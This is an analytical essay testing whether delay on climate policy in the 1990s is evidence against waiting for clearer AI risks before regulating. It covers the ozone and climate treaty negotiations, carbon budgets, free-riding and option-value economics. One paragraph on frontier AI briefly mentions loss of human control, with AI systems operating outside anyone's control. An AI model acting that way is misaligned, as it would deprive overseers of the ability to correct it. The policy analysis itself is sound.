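# Climate policy delay as evidence about waiting for clearer AI risks

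## The argument from climate delay and the ideas behind it

The argument from climate delay holds that governments should not wait to make rules for artificial intelligence, because they waited on climate change and waiting made the problem harder. In 1992, governments agreed a climate treaty without binding limits on emissions. Some of them thought the science too uncertain for limits, and some wanted more countries to commit first. Emissions kept rising, and the agreements that followed at Kyoto in 1997 and Paris in 2015 were weak. Researchers and politicians have since applied the lesson to AI. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a short paper by 25 researchers, that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that "for AI, decades could be too long".

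Put so briefly, the argument runs together several claims that need separate checking. Written out, it has five steps:

1. Governments chose to wait on climate change.
2. The wait raised the cost of later action.
3. Firmer science did not bring strong agreement.
4. Earlier action was possible and would have worked better.
5. AI is like climate change in the respects that matter.

Steps 1 to 4 are historical claims, and step 5 is a comparison. Each can fail separately. Step 1 fails if governments had no real choice, for instance because the largest emitters would have walked away from any treaty that set limits. Step 2 fails if little was lost by waiting, because clean technology improved in the meantime or because governments learned something that improved their later decisions (economists call the gain from postponing a hard-to-reverse decision until more is known "option value"). Step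 3 is easier to defend. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a paper on the global governance of AI, describes climate change as a slow crisis with a fairly clear scientific consensus, "and yet action remains difficult". Someone could still dispute how weak the agreements are. Step 4 is the hardest to test, since nobody can rerun the 1990s with limits in place. If only step 5 fails, the historical account is sound but is weak evidence about AI.

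Steps 3 and 4 are also in tension. If firmer science failed to produce strong agreements, then something besides uncertainty was holding governments back, perhaps the cost of giving up coal or the fear that rivals would not follow. That obstacle probably existed in 1992 too. A defender of the argument has to explain why early action would have overcome it when decades of better evidence did not. The obstacle may have been smaller then and grown with every new power station, but that is a further historical claim that needs its own evidence.

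Even with all five steps, the conclusion depends on a judgement about the harm of acting too soon. Bengio and colleagues stated openly that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are more guarded in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with contributions from more than 100 experts. They call the choice an evidence dilemma because early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave societies exposed to serious harm. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, defends a narrower claim, that uncertainty alone should not rule out regulation. Under its reasoning, policymakers could still decide against a rule because the uncertain benefits of AI outweigh the uncertain harms. The climate record holds little evidence about the harm done by acting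 too soon, because governments did not rush into strict worldwide limits on CO2 in the 1990s.

### Two kinds of waiting

People who speak of "waiting" on climate often confuse two kinds of delay. A government may wait for scientific certainty about how bad the problem is, or it may wait for other countries to accept limits too.

Two months into his presidency, George W. Bush raised both limited participation and incomplete evidence in a letter to four senators, but he used them against different policies. Bush (2001), in *Letter to Members of the Senate on the Kyoto Protocol*, opposed the protocol, which set emission targets only for industrialised states, "because it exempts 80 percent of the world" and because he expected it to harm the US economy. He cited "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge" about causes and solutions when he argued against making power plants in the US cut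 their CO2.

Within months, after a report from the National Academy of Sciences, Bush accepted that global warming was real but continued to reject Kyoto, according to ACHR News, a trade paper for the heating and cooling industry. In *Press Release on Global Climate Change*, Bush (2001) said the Academy could not tell him how much natural fluctuations had contributed, how far and how fast the climate would change, or what level of warming would be dangerous. His doubts had shifted from whether the world was warming to how much it would warm, which a government can keep questioning for a very long time.

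The distinction matters because research can, at least in principle, end a wait for certainty, while ending a wait for other countries takes bargaining, money, pressure, or somebody willing to go first. One country's wait also gives other countries a reason to wait. David Sandalow, who had worked on climate at the State Department under Bill Clinton, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Turns His Back on Global Warming Treaty* that other governments now had "two bad choices", to carry on with Kyoto without the United States or to delay while Washington decided what to do.

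In the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), governments had already rejected, on paper, both waiting for scientific certainty and waiting for everyone else to act. Article 3(3) says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone precautionary measures, though these should also be cost-effective (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*). Article 3(1) asks developed countries to take the lead, which means acting before others do. But states that wanted to wait could still cite the preamble, which notes "many uncertainties" in climate predictions and calls for "the widest possible cooperation by all countries" (United Nations, 1992).

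Demands for more evidence are also sometimes insincere. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) treats them as a familiar tactic for delaying regulation and protecting an industry, with fossil fuels around 1985 as an example. This complicates step 1, because a government that waits out of honest doubt about the science is making a different choice from one that uses doubt as an excuse, and better science would change only the first government's decision.

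### Why warming follows total emissions

Step 2 rests partly on physics. Sulphur dioxide from a coal plant leaves the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, so the air clears soon after the plant fits a filter. Oceans and plants absorb part of the carbon dioxide people emit, but much of the rest stays in the air for centuries or longer. Each year's emissions therefore add to what remains from earlier years, and the temperature depends on the running total.

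The best estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, is that every 1000 billion tonnes of CO2 emitted raises the global temperature by 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. The relationship is nearly linear. People emitted about 2390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, which at that rate would cause roughly 1.08°C of warming. This is close to the 1.06°C observed by the 2010s, although the observed figure also includes heating from other gases and cooling from particles in the air.

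It follows that steady emissions do not mean a steady temperature. If the world emitted exactly the same amount every year, it would go on warming at a constant rate. The warming from CO2 stops only at net zero, when people remove as much CO2 from the air as they put in. It also follows that any temperature limit implies a carbon budget, the total CO2 that people can still emit while keeping warming below that level. (The IPCC attaches a probability to each budget, since the 0.45 is itself uncertain.)

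Each year of waiting to cut emissions takes two years off the time available to phase them out, assuming emissions stay flat during the wait and then fall in a straight line to zero. Let *B* be the remaining carbon budget and *E* the yearly emissions. A straight-line phase-out over *T* years emits ½ × *E* × *T* in total, the area of a triangle. Setting that equal to *B* gives *T* = 2*B*/*E*. If the world waits *d* years first, the budget shrinks to *B* − *dE*, and the time left for the phase-out becomes 2*B*/*E* − 2*d*. With a budget of 1000 billion tonnes and emissions of 40 billion a year, starting at once allows 50 years. Starting ten years later allows 30, and the cut needed each year rises from 0.8 to about 1.3 billion tonnes. If emissions grow during the wait, as they did after 1992, even less time is left.

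This result is about tonnes of emissions, so it does not by itself establish step 2, which is about cost. Cheaper solar panels could in principle make steep cuts later cost less than gradual cuts would have cost earlier. The result does show that each year of unchanged emissions makes a fixed temperature limit harder to keep, whatever happens to prices.

The climate is also slow to show the effects of a decision. The IPCC expects differences in temperature trends between low-emission and high-emission futures to take up to about 20 years to emerge from natural variability. Natural swings can hide the trend too, as they partly did from 1998 to 2012, while the oceans kept warming. A country that waits for an unmistakable signal will emit much more in the meantime. Some of the damage then can't be undone on any political timescale. Even if people removed CO2 from the air on a large scale, sea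 level rise would take centuries to millennia to reverse.

### Lock-in, treaties and free-riding

Delay might be more expensive because of lock-in as well as physics. Lock-in means that past investment, rules and interests make a later change of course more expensive or politically harder. A coal plant has a working life of decades, and its CO2 over the remaining years is part of what climate researchers call committed emissions. Its owners, workers and customers would lose by its early closure. In his letter to the senators, Bush observed that coal generated more than half of US electricity, and he cited an Energy Department analysis which found that caps on CO2 would push generators from coal to gas and raise power prices significantly. Both arguments against acting depended on plants that already existed. The negotiators of 1992 had already recognised in the preamble the "special difficulties"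 of countries whose economies depend on fossil fuels.

The treaty they wrote is a framework convention, which sets aims, principles and procedures and leaves specific limits to later agreements. Article 2 sets the aim of stabilising greenhouse gases in the air at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate, but does not name the level. Other articles establish a regular conference of the member states, a secretariat, a scientific advisory body and a channel for money to poorer countries. This design lets states join early with few obligations and begin reporting and meeting, but it postpones the hardest decision, which they may never make.

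The convention sets no binding target for emissions, meaning a limit that a state has a legal duty to meet. Under Article 4(2), which appears in an annex to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 15 December 1993* (1994), industrialised states "shall" adopt policies to limit their emissions and "shall" report on them. But returning to 1990 levels by the end of the decade is only an aim, introduced by the phrase "with the aim of returning". A state that adopted policies and filed its reports but exceeded its 1990 level therefore broke no legal limit. Even if states had met the aim, emissions held at the 1990 level would have kept adding to the total.

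States avoid binding targets partly because they can free-ride, enjoying the benefits of other countries' restraint without sharing the cost. Suppose each of ten equal countries can make an emissions cut that costs it 3 and brings benefits worth 10, shared equally among the ten. A country that cuts alone pays 3 and gains 1, leaving it 2 worse off. If all ten cut, each pays 3 and gains 10, for a net gain of 7. But a country that holds back while the other nine cut gains 9 and pays nothing, so each has a reason to stay out of an agreement that would benefit them all.

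Real countries differ in size, wealth and exposure to harm, so the numbers are only an illustration. But the structure explains why waiting until everyone joins can look sensible to each government and still leave all countries worse off. Bush said in 2001 that the United States produced almost 20 percent of the world's man-made greenhouse emissions. By that figure, about four fifths of emissions were outside its control, and every other country could make the same complaint about an even larger share.

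### Frontier AI and the risks in dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering scientific questions. In their 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and harm to society at large. The evidence for these risks is uneven. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The gravest malfunction is loss of human control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring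 will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The harms to society include lost jobs and a weakening of people's capacity to think and choose for themselves, and economists disagree about whether new work will replace the old. Waiting for clearer evidence therefore means different things for different risks. There is already a good deal of evidence on cyberattacks, but it might take an actual loss of control to convince every sceptic of that risk.

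### What one historical case can prove about another

A single case can refute a general rule. Climate change, for example, is a counterexample to the claim that governments act firmly once the science is firm. A single case can also show how an outcome came about. But it cannot show how often waiting ends badly, because no one can observe what would have happened if governments had acted in 1992, and because the people who choose the case usually know how it turned out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) relies less on any one case by drawing on several histories, including those of internet governance, consumer products and energy policy.

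In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and answered critics who think the two technologies are too different to compare. Hatz argues that scholars can borrow concepts from nuclear history, take warning from approaches that failed and get ambitious proposals heard, even if the two technologies are not closely alike. Copying a policy from one to the other does require a close match. The argument from climate delay also requires a fairly close match, because it includes a prediction that waiting on AI will turn out the way waiting on climate did.

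The argument therefore depends heavily on step 5. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that both problems require global coordination and involve a conflict between immediate economic interests and collective safety, but that AI moves faster, involves more diverse actors and has more immediate competitive stakes. An article from Tech Policy Press points to another apparent difference, the weaker scientific consensus on AI. By 2001, climate scientists agreed very strongly that humans were responsible for the warming. AI's greater speed makes a long wait more dangerous, but the weaker consensus makes it harder to know which rules to write.

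The choice of case also matters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* compares climate policy with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that cut the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, and credits the protocol's success to clear science, available substitutes and money for developing countries. Someone who started from ozone would be far more hopeful about what firm science can do. Governments negotiated the protocol and the UN climate convention within five years of each other, and many of the same states took part, so comparing the two gives better evidence than either one alone.

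## 1985 to 1992: binding limits for ozone, none for climate

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying this ozone. Governments took until March 1985 to respond with a treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It contained a general duty to protect the ozone layer and arrangements for joint research, but no limits on CFCs. Governments did arrange to negotiate limits, through a resolution introduced by the United States that directed the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to start talks on a binding protocol. Hecht and Tirpak, two officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), call this resolution the springboard for the 1987 Montreal Protocol in their 1995 history,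 *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*.

### Ozone: cuts before proof

Under the protocol, industrialised countries had to cut CFCs in stages to half their 1986 level by 1999, and to freeze halons, which were common in fire extinguishers, at their 1986 level. Developing countries had ten more years for each step. The same percentage cut took more effort in some countries than in others. Parson and Zeckhauser (1993) note in *Equal Measures and Fair Burdens* that the halving applied both to countries that had already removed CFCs from spray cans and to countries that had done nothing and could still make the easy cuts.

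Article 4 put pressure on countries that stayed out of the protocol. Members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force, so producers outside the treaty would lose their customers in member countries. Article 6 required members to reassess the cuts at least every four years from 1990, in light of new science and technology. In 1987 governments had agreed to cut CFCs by half. In London in 1990 they agreed to eliminate CFCs and halons by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadlines up to 1996 for CFCs and 1994 for halons.

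They made that first promise without knowing what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. British scientists reported the hole in May 1985, two months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention. Many chemists suspected chlorine from CFCs, but other researchers proposed natural causes such as changes in the circulation of polar air. When negotiators met in Montreal in September 1987, they had a well-supported theory that CFCs could destroy ozone, but nobody had established that CFCs were causing the hole. According to Hecht and Tirpak, a US expedition confirmed the British measurements only after the signing in Montreal.

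Doubts about the evidence nearly weakened the American position. Declassified papers described in *U.S. Climate Change Policy in the 1980s* (Wampler, 2015) show a fight inside Ronald Reagan's cabinet in the spring and summer of 1987. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, the trade representative's office and the budget office wanted to scale back the proposed CFC cuts, and they questioned both the science and the effect on US industry. The State Department replied that a reversal would damage the country's credibility. Its lawyers added that the government might have to act anyway. Officials had already said on the record that continued CFC use carried a large risk of ozone depletion, and the lawyers thought the courts would overturn an EPA decision not to regulate. Reagan overruled the dissenters.

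George Shultz, the secretary of state, later explained that he and Reagan had asked the sceptics in the cabinet to admit to "at least a little doubt" about their own view and to support the treaty as an "insurance policy". They did not try to win the scientific argument. Advocates of early rules for AI now use similar reasoning, which a conservative US president accepted in 1987 over objections from his own cabinet.

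Wampler reports that the European Community (EC, the forerunner of the European Union), Japan and the Soviet Union had all tried to narrow, soften or delay the ozone cuts while the United States pressed for more. Within about two years, the roles were reversed on climate, with the EC pressing for stronger action and the United States resisting. It is therefore hard to explain either side's conduct by a settled attitude to scientific uncertainty. The two problems also differed in that CO2 came from a far wider range of industries than CFCs did.

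### The IPCC: a scientific panel with two purposes

UNEP hoped to repeat its success at Vienna. In 1985 its planners called for a climate convention, and it helped organise a meeting of scientists in Villach, Austria. The scientists concluded that, with other greenhouse gases adding to the effect of CO2, warming equivalent to a doubling of CO2 could come by about 2030. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, then wrote to Shultz urging the United States to act.

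Hecht and Tirpak took part in the meeting of US agencies that discussed a reply. Most of the agencies opposed talks on a convention. Senior officials in Washington thought the evidence was inconsistent and incomplete, and did not justify measures that would probably be expensive. The Department of Energy objected that the Villach report was not the work of government officials. The EPA and the State Department, which favoured a convention, suggested a new scientific assessment controlled by governments, and all sides could agree to that. Some agencies wanted it to "buy time". Others remembered that a joint assessment of ozone science had helped to build agreement before the Montreal Protocol. The proposal became the IPCC, which governments set up in 1988.

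The evidence for the wish to buy time is the recollection of two participants whose agency was on the other side of the argument. If they are right, the plan backfired, because the panel's first report led directly to the negotiations that some of its sponsors had hoped to put off. An official assessment can therefore delay a decision for two years but make it harder to avoid afterwards.

In that report, published in 1990, the IPCC was certain that human emissions were increasing the greenhouse gases in the air and that the increase would warm the surface. It also calculated with confidence that holding CO2 at its 1990 concentration would take an immediate cut of more than 60 percent in human emissions. It was much less sure how much warming to expect, and put climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2 in the air, between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The main gaps concerned clouds,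 oceans and ice sheets, and the IPCC had little confidence in regional forecasts. The planet had warmed over the previous century by about as much as the models implied, but natural variability could also have produced a change of that size. The IPCC did not expect to detect the human contribution unequivocally for a decade or more.

Climate scientists in 1990, somewhat like ozone scientists in 1987, had a strong theory and a suggestive observation but no proof that the theory explained the observation. The range for climate sensitivity was wide, but the IPCC did not recommend waiting for it to narrow. Hecht and Tirpak quote its advice that governments begin with measures they could justify "even in the face of significant uncertainties", and its judgement that the basic conclusions were "unlikely to change significantly".

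Governments knew much less about the damage from warming and the cost of preventing it. The panel had separate working groups on impacts and on policy responses, and Hecht and Tirpak found their reports uneven. The impacts group had few global studies to draw on, and its report was close to a compendium of research in progress. In the policy group, which the United States chaired, governments were already rehearsing the treaty negotiations. At the panel's last meeting in 1990, in Sweden, members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, wanted the word "safe" inserted at every mention of nuclear power or energy efficiency. The Soviet delegation argued for including the work of Mikhail Budyko, a climatologist who believed that warming would benefit farming in his country. The delegates compromised at dawn on the day most of them were due to leave.

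### Washington's terms for a climate treaty

At first the United States wanted to know more about the effects of climate change, and about the full range of possible responses, before it would consider a treaty. The State Department official William Nitze stated this position to UNEP's governing council in March 1988, and said that any response would have to take account of "other social and economic goals" (National Security Archive, 2026).

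The tone changed after George H. W. Bush took office in January 1989. As a candidate, he had promised to use "the White House effect" against the greenhouse effect. A State Department briefing from his first weeks in office, described by Wampler, warned that "we simply cannot wait" because inaction would cost too much. James Baker, the new secretary of state, told an IPCC working group that the world probably could not wait for scientists to resolve every uncertainty before acting. But Baker then withdrew from climate policy because of a possible conflict of interest, and the cabinet lost its most senior advocate of early action.

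Baker's speech also set out what became the core of US policy. While scientists refined their estimates, he said, governments should take prudent steps that made sense on other grounds, such as saving energy, planting forests and cutting CFCs. Officials called this "no regrets". According to a State Department paper of February 1989, uncertainty about clouds and oceans made the cost of a major cut in fossil fuel use hard to justify politically, but there were measures that "we would never regret, whether or not global warming ever occurs". The policy lets a government act at once without settling the scientific argument, but it rules out any measure whose main benefit is a cooler climate. Under this policy, a coal plant that produces cheap electricity stays open, however much CO2 it emits.

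By August 1989 officials were planning for a treaty, and Nitze wrote a memorandum on its possible contents. According to the National Security Archive, its first principle was the widest possible participation, especially by the most populous and highest-emitting states. Nitze recommended the Vienna Convention as the model because it had established broad principles and a forum for further talks without contentious provisions on liability, money or enforcement. He also defined the treaty's purpose narrowly, writing that "protecting the climate per se is not our objective" because the concern was harm to social, environmental and economic well-being.

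The Vienna Convention was an ambiguous model for a climate treaty because it was only a framework, yet it had led to binding cuts in two and a half years. European governments wanted a climate agreement with targets and dates from the start, like the Montreal Protocol. The White House wanted only a framework. According to Hecht and Tirpak, nobody in the administration was prepared to endorse a binding protocol or emissions targets.

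Targets had entered the debate in June 1988, when a conference in Toronto called for a 20 percent cut in CO2. In November 1989 representatives of 68 countries met at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, where the United States, supported by Japan and the Soviet Union, blocked a declaration with specific goals. In October 1990 EC ministers resolved to stabilise the Community's total CO2 emissions at the 1990 level by 2000. The Council of the European Union still cited this objective when it approved the convention three years later.

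The UN General Assembly set up a negotiating committee in December 1990, and it first met in Washington in February 1991. The United States presented a national programme that it said would bring its greenhouse emissions in 2000 to or below their 1987 level. It also argued for a "comprehensive approach" that covered every greenhouse gas and counted carbon stored in forests. There was a good scientific case for this, but because CFCs are greenhouse gases, a government could have met part of a climate promise with cuts it already owed under the ozone treaty. The Europeans objected, and the United States eventually dropped CFCs from the plan.

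Other governments proposed compromises. Japan suggested "pledge and review", in which each country would state its plans and others would examine its record. Environmental groups called it "hedge and retreat", and the developing countries' group rejected it. Governments returned to a similar idea two decades later. Britain offered to support the comprehensive approach, excluding CFCs, if the United States would accept targets in phases, but the United States refused.

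### Doubt about the science and fear of the cost

According to Parson and Zeckhauser, the United States gave three reasons for opposing targets. The first was that targets were premature given the state of climate science. The second was that they would commit countries to expensive measures that might be hard to reverse if they later proved unnecessary. The third was that narrow targets for CO2 would get in the way of a broader long-term system. Only the first reason is about the science alone. The second is an argument from option value, because waiting is valuable only if a government is unsure what it will decide and would find it expensive to change course. The same argument can also support acting early, since a tonne of CO2 can no longer be kept out of the air once a plant has emitted it. The United States counted only the money that could not be recovered if a measure such as converting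 a power station proved premature.

Hecht and Tirpak write that the United States rejected targets "largely based on projected economic impacts". They trace the decision to three of the president's advisers: chief of staff John Sununu, budget director Richard Darman, and Michael Boskin, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers. Boskin said the country would be betting its economy on a climate treaty. All three worried about open-ended payments to poorer countries. Sununu and Darman had already fought the fund that helped developing countries replace CFCs, because they feared it would set a precedent for later treaties.

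White House advisers had no reliable estimate of what an emissions target would cost. Boskin's council estimated in 1990 that switching to cleaner energy would cost the United States between $800 billion and $3.6 trillion by 2100. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a gradual carbon tax would reduce national output by 1 to 2 percent. Another congressional office reported in 1991 that the country could cut CO2 emissions by about 30 percent within 25 years at minimal cost, and the National Academy of Sciences found that greenhouse gas emissions could be cut by 10 to 40 percent at low cost. The advisers took the spread of estimates as a reason to avoid a commitment.

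Scientific doubt did play a part. The advisers did not believe that the evidence for warming justified the cost of preventing it, and Sununu told the cabinet that the climate models were fundamentally flawed. White House staff read a report from the Marshall Institute, a Washington research group. The report opposed any policy response and predicted that better computer models would provide answers in three to five years. Doubt about the science is hard to separate completely from concern about cost, because an official who thinks a measure is ruinous will demand more proof of the danger than one who thinks it is cheap.

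In April 1992, just before the final negotiating session, the US administration published a new analysis in which it estimated that its existing programmes would bring US emissions in 2000 to within 1.5 to 6 percent of stabilisation. Other governments assumed that the White House could now accept the European target, since the US was almost there already, but it still refused. At this last stage, its officials cited uncertainty about the US economy, not about the atmosphere. They feared that faster growth, a larger population or a change in fuel prices would push emissions higher, and that a binding target would then force them to take measures with unpredictable economic effects.

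The following April a new president, Bill Clinton, made it a national goal to return emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, although there had been no scientific breakthrough in the meantime. Congress then failed to pass his proposed energy tax, and his plan to reach the goal had to rely heavily on voluntary programmes. The White House no longer objected on scientific grounds after the change of president, but objections to the cost remained. This is only one episode, and Hecht and Tirpak worked for an agency that had lost many arguments with the White House, so they had some reason to stress economics over honest doubt about the science. But Wampler, working from the archives twenty years later, also found that the elder Bush retreated in the face of opposition from business.

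It is not clear that European governments were ready to bear the cost of cutting emissions either. Hecht and Tirpak suspect that many of them adopted targets partly to show leadership by challenging Washington, after little modeling of the economic effects. Germany promised a cut of at least 25 percent, which observers thought possible only because reunification was likely to lower emissions. The EC planned to rely mainly on a carbon and energy tax, but its members had still not agreed on one by 1994. Hecht and Tirpak were defending their own country's record, but the stalled tax is still a reason not to assume that a binding treaty was available in 1992 and that only the United States blocked it. European governments might have signed such a treaty and then missed its targets.

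### How a target became an aim

About two weeks before the last session, the other governments concluded that the United States would not change its position. President Bush had also refused to say whether he would attend the June summit in Rio de Janeiro until he had a satisfactory text. Britain judged that a convention without the United States would be a serious loss, so its negotiators went to the State Department and drafted the final compromise, a paragraph that both sides could sign. The European governments accepted it, some reluctantly. They could have adopted binding limits among themselves, but they preferred a weaker treaty that included the largest emitter. In the terms of the argument from delay, they were waiting for the United States, which was waiting for better information.

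The British paragraph became Article 4(2). A plain target needs a level and a date, and the negotiators carefully put them in different subparagraphs. In subparagraph (a), industrialised states recognise that a return "by the end of the present decade to earlier levels" of emissions would contribute to changing the long-term trend, but the text does not name the earlier year. Subparagraph (b), on reporting, gives the level, 1990. A reader has to combine the two to find the European proposal.

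The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Completion of a Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992), the chairman's working papers of 30 April, contains an earlier version of the text. It describes the return of emissions to 1990 levels as a "guideline" and a return to earlier levels as "an appropriate signal" from developed countries. A note explains that these subparagraphs were drafted separately from the rest of the article, which fits the account of a private deal. Over the next nine days the guideline became an aim, but neither word created a legal limit.

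Each side could describe the result as it liked, and Parson and Zeckhauser argue that this ambiguity made signing possible. The statements at Rio support this view. When the EC and its members signed, they reaffirmed their objective of stabilising CO2 at the 1990 level by 2000. George H. W. Bush (1992), in *Statement on Signing the Framework Convention on Climate Change*, did not mention 1990 levels. He presented the treaty as requiring countries to draw up and publish national programmes, and praised the flexibility to revise them as new science came in.

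Governments agreed more easily on the ultimate objective. The EC had proposed the aim that became Article 2, and the wording was close to final by December 1991, in the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Consolidated Working Document* (1991). Under the article, the world should also stabilise greenhouse gases soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, for food production to remain secure and for economic development to continue. Governments had argued for two years over a target based on the 1990 level of emissions, but meeting it would have been only a first step towards stabilisation. According to Hecht and Tirpak, an IPCC panel found in 1994 that the concentration of CO2 would keep rising for at least 200 years if emissions were capped at then-current levels. It had been about 350 parts per million in 1988 and would reach about 500 by the end of the twenty-first century.

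The precaution clause also changed during the talks. The December 1991 draft ruled out scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "[cost-effective] measures", with square brackets because delegations still disagreed about the adjective. Keeping it there would have protected only cost-effective measures from delay. In the final Article 3(3), the negotiators moved it to a separate phrase. A government could no longer justify delay under the convention by scientific uncertainty alone, but it could still object that a measure cost too much, which had been the most influential objection in Washington.

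The negotiators also avoided the kind of trade pressure they had used to protect the ozone layer. The 1991 draft would have barred countries from restricting trade on climate grounds without a decision by the treaty's members. The final Article 3(5) only warns against climate measures that amount to "a disguised restriction on international trade". The convention contains no penalty for countries that stay outside it.

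| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | March 1985 | May 1992 |
| Limits by the end of 1992 | Binding: CFCs to half the 1986 level by 1999, later tightened to a full phase-out by 1996 | None binding: an aim of returning to 1990 levels |
| Developing countries | The same cuts, ten years later | No aim for emissions, but a duty to report, with money from richer states |
| Trade with non-members | Ban on importing the controlled chemicals | No measures |
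| Review | From 1990, at least every four years | At the first conference of members, and again by the end of 1998 |

### What governments did not postpone

Governments put off binding limits, but they built institutions before they had firm proof of human influence on the climate. They began negotiating the 1992 convention within months of the IPCC's first report and finished in fifteen months, when the panel still thought unequivocal detection was a decade or more away. In the preamble, the convention's members recognised a need for developed countries to take "immediate action in a flexible manner" as "a first step" (United Nations).

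The treaty obliged every member to publish an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions and draw up a national programme. Industrialised states had to submit detailed reports within six months of the treaty taking effect for them. The conference of members had to meet within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and annually after that unless it decided otherwise. In addition to the scientific advisory body, governments created a second standing committee to assess how well they were carrying out the treaty (United Nations). This work was a substitute for binding targets, but it was also a precondition for them, because nobody could have checked compliance with a later limit without the inventories.

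Funding helped bring developing countries into the treaty. Many of them held that the industrialised world had caused the problem and should solve it, and some thought they should have no obligations at all. India proposed that developing countries take on commitments to the extent that richer ones paid for them, and the negotiators wrote a version of this into the treaty. The United States had resisted such payments, but in February 1992 it offered $50 million to the Global Environment Facility, a new international fund, and $25 million for studies to help poorer countries measure their emissions. By September 1994, the studies programme had helped nearly 50 countries.

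Countries ratified the convention quickly. According to United Nations records, the United States ratified it on 15 October 1992, before any other industrialised country, followed by China in January 1993 and India that November. The fiftieth ratification came in December, and the convention entered into force on 21 March 1994. The wide participation that Nitze had prioritised in 1989 was largely in place within two years of the signing. It had been easy to obtain because members had promised so little.

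The convention also had a way to correct its main omission. At their first conference, its members had to review whether the commitments in Article 4(2) were adequate, and they could amend them. This was weaker than the arrangement at Vienna, where governments had ordered talks on a protocol without first deciding whether they needed one. Parson and Zeckhauser report that at a meeting in Geneva in December 1992, some governments and environmental groups called for negotiations on a CO2 protocol to begin at once rather than wait for the review.

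## The 1990s dispute over waiting for better science

The White House opposed emission targets in 1992 partly because it might later regret the money spent on meeting them. During the 1990s, economists built that worry into models and tried to calculate how long a government should wait. Some who took global warming seriously still concluded that most of the emission cuts should come later. Others changed a few assumptions and found that the same delay would be expensive.

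### Regretting the emissions or regretting the money

Economists first worked out option value for wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people can develop at any time but can never restore. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. If nobody yet knows how much future generations will value the land in its wild state, building on it now gives up the chance to use what people learn later. An owner who compares only the average benefits of building and not building will therefore build too soon, even if the owner doesn't mind taking risks. According to the OECD, there is a gain from waiting only if the decision is hard to reverse, its results are uncertain, and there is some prospect of learning more.

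A government can regret either waiting or acting on climate, because it cannot recover the CO2 that a coal plant has emitted or the money it spent on replacing the plant. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied these two irreversible losses and found that theory alone does not determine which should weigh more. In an earlier model of Kolstad's, faster learning called for lower initial emissions if all spending on pollution controls was recoverable. If some of it was not, faster learning could call for either lower or higher initial emissions.

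Kolstad then modelled the problem numerically in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), and found no significant effect from the build-up of greenhouse gases and a small one from money sunk in controls, which favours a slower start. A government can respond to bad news by cutting its future emissions, so its past emissions limit its choices only if the news is so bad that it wishes it could take CO2 back out of the air. Alistair and David Ulph reached a related conclusion in 1997, that the prospect of better information does not by itself justify lower emissions today.

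Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, showed how large the value of waiting could be. In his main example, a country emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year and can stop permanently for $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year at present. That figure drifts up and down at random, by about 20 percent a year, and is as likely to improve as to get worse on average. The country should act once the yearly harm per ton reaches

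*θ\** = [*γ*/(*γ* − 1)] × *k* × *r* × (*r* + *δ*),

where *k* is the cost of ending one ton of yearly emissions ($6,667), *r* is the discount rate (the yearly rate at which economists mark down future costs and benefits, here 4 percent), and *δ* is the share of the pollutant that decays each year (2 percent). The terms after the bracket come to $16, which is the threshold in an ordinary cost-benefit test. The bracket is the correction for uncertainty. Its *γ* is the positive solution of ½*σ*²*γ*(*γ* − 1) = *r*, where *σ* is the size of the random drift. With a drift of 20 percent, *γ* is 2 and the bracket doubles the threshold to $32. At today's $20, then, the ordinary test favours acting at once and Pindyck's rule is to wait. If the drift is 40 percent, the threshold rises to almost $60.

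More uncertainty always means more delay in this model, which seems to support the White House. But Pindyck assumed that a country that adopts the policy commits to its entire future cost, while a country that waits a year adds only one year's emissions. He conceded that the first assumption may be extreme, since governments can repeal a tax or relax a standard. The threshold also depends heavily on how fast the pollutant decays. For a pollutant that never decayed, the same formula gives a threshold of about $21, barely above the current harm. CO2 is much closer to that case than to the one in the example.

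### Reaching the same CO2 level by a later route

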